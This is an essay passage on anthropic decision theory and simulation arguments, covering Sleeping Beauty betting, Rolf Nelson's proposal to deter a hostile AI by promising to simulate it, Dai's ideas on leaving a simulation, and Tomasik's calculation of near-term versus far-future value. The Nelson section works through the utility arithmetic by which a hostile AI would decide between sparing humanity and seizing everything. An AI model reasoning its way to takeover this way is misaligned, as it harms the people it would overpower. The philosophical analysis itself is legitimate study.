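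Several writers have tried to settle the probability question by looking at such losses. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), which concerns beliefs about who and when one is, concludes that if the payoffs from separate awakenings add up, a causal thirder always maximises her expected payout, while a causal halfer sometimes does not. Armstrong would reply that adding the payoffs already assumes a particular attitude to the copies. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) gives Beauty a different aim, the fastest growth of her wealth. She then wants the same bets on Sunday as when she wakes, and nobody can sell her a combination of bets that is certain to lose. This aim suits one woman whose wealth carries over from one awakening to the next, but it is harder to apply to copies in separate universes, who have no shared wealth to grow.

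Armstrong's calculations rely on the copies being identical, which distant agents rarely are. He extends the method to agents who will accept any link between their decisions that becomes true if both believe it. If each copy has an independent 50 per cent chance of valuing the coupon at an extra 5p because it likes the colour, the copies can still count on deciding alike when the price is below 67p or above 72p, but not in between. If distant agents differ in more serious ways, their decisions will be linked in fewer cases.

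### Promising to simulate an AI

In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested a way to influence a hostile AI before anyone had built it. People would promise that, if they built a friendly AI, they would have it simulate many hostile ones, each believing it had just gained power over the real world. The friendly AI would let the simulated AIs that spared humanity continue with their projects and shut down the rest. A real hostile AI could not rule out that it was one of the simulated ones, so it might spare humanity as a precaution.

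The proposal depends on whether the AI values what happens in simulations. Suppose a real hostile AI gets 100 units from taking everything and 90 from cooperating, which means leaving humanity a share. A simulated one gets 50 units if it cooperates and none if it doesn't. Let s be the weight the AI gives to simulated outcomes, between 0 and 1. If it thinks there is an even chance that it is simulated, the expected value is 45 + 25s for cooperating and 50 for taking everything, so it cooperates only if s is above 0.2. If it thinks the chance is one in ten, the expected value is at most 86 for cooperating and 90 for taking everything, so it takes everything whatever s is.

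An AI that wants to complete a long calculation has no reason to discount simulated results, since a calculation done in a simulation is still done. An AI that wants steel paperclips in the outermost physical universe would set s at zero and act as though it were certainly real. *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Tomasik, 2016) quotes a remark by Michael Vassar that describes this attitude. He said that if you think you are Napoleon, and everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, you should still act like Napoleon, because your actions matter a lot if you are right. An AI that wants paperclips in "my world", meaning the surroundings it can perceive, would count simulated paperclips.

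The people who make the promise need far-reaching values as well. They would have to spend resources on the simulations in a history where they had already won, to protect people in a history where they had lost. This resembles Dai's case of the predictor who asks for $100 after the coin has landed heads. If the winners care only about their own history, they have no reason to keep the promise once they are safe, and an AI that understands them will not believe the promise.

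An AI that values distant branches of the quantum world could have reason to spare humanity in its own branch even if it were certain where it was. In return, people in another branch would complete its calculation, provided it trusted them to do so. But there are many possible hostile AIs with different goals, and rewarding all of them might use up most of what humanity had won in the branches where it prevailed.

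### Richer universes and short-lived ones

Carlsmith describes an early and influential argument from Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". Bostrom argues that if humanity settles space, the reachable universe could sustain an astronomical number of happy lives, so utilitarians should give priority to making such a future more likely. Wei Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* considers whether even more might be at stake elsewhere. If every mathematical structure exists, universes with far more computing power than ours probably contain many simulations of our universe, and Dai thinks we could probably leave some of them. We might exploit a flaw in the computer or in its operators' psychology, or the operators might let us out from altruism or because they wanted someone to talk to.

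Suppose a richer universe could support a billion times as many happy lives as ours. A one in a million chance of gaining full use of it would then be worth a thousand times as much as the certainty of filling our own. That overstates the gain, because the richer universe's inhabitants may already be using its resources well. Still, a person's domain could change her priorities here, since somebody who cares only about the universe she can see has no reason to pursue such a chance. A simulation that people can leave is not fully isolated, and Carlsmith notes that it is unclear whether effects on a level of reality that simulates ours should count as effects on "the future".

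Tomasik discusses a trade-off in the other direction, in which simulations make it more important to help people and animals now. Let E be the amount of experience on Earth over the next century or two, and N the amount that an average space-settling civilisation will eventually produce in its computers. T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of that future experience, which may be more intense or easier to shape. D is a discount for how hard it is to influence anything so remote. On the real Earth, work on the far future is worth N × T × D and help in the near term is worth E. Since N could be astronomically larger than E, work on the far future seems far more valuable.

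But advanced civilisations may also simulate planets like ours. Tomasik expects most of these simulations to be short, because many short ones take no more computing power than a single long one. An altruist's copies inside them make the same choices as she does. When they help those around them, the help is as real as hers, but their work on the far future achieves nothing because their simulations end too soon. With one real Earth and three simulated ones, near-term help does good on all four, while work on the far future does good only on the real one, so the far future's advantage falls to a quarter of what it was.

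If F is the share of all that future experience that consists of simulated planets like ours, there are F × N/E simulated Earths for every real one. The ratio of the far future's importance (L) to the near term's (S) is then

L/S = (N × T × D/E) ÷ (1 + F × N/E) = T × D/(E/N + F).

A bigger future also contains more simulated copies of the altruist, so the ratio no longer grows without limit as N increases but stays below T × D/F.

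Tomasik roughly estimates T at 10⁴, D at 10⁻³ and F at 10⁻⁶, which still makes the far future about ten million times as important as the near term. He stresses that other inputs could reverse this result, and that F might be close to 1 or below 10⁻¹⁵. But changing F alone cannot reverse it. With his values for T and D, the far future would still be about 10 times as important even if almost all future experience consisted of simulated planets. Helping in the near term matters more only if the far future is also harder to influence than he assumes, or if its experiences matter less.

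The altruist can reach the same ratio without valuing anything outside her own surroundings. If she thinks of herself as one person with a one in four chance of living on the real Earth, her far-future work has a one in four chance of mattering, while her near-term help matters wherever she is. Tomasik's argument can therefore persuade both someone who cares only about whichever world she is in and someone who cares about all four. It makes less sense to a person with narrow own-world utility, who gives no weight to the simulated beings around her copies. She would also have to ignore most of the far future, because Tomasik assumes that most of its experience will also occur in computers.

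If identical lives count only once, the far future could regain its original advantage, because helping the same animal in four places would be no better than helping it in one. That depends on whether the animals are identical. Tomasik requires only that the altruist's copies receive the same sensory inputs and make the same choices for some period, so animals the copies don't see may live quite different lives.
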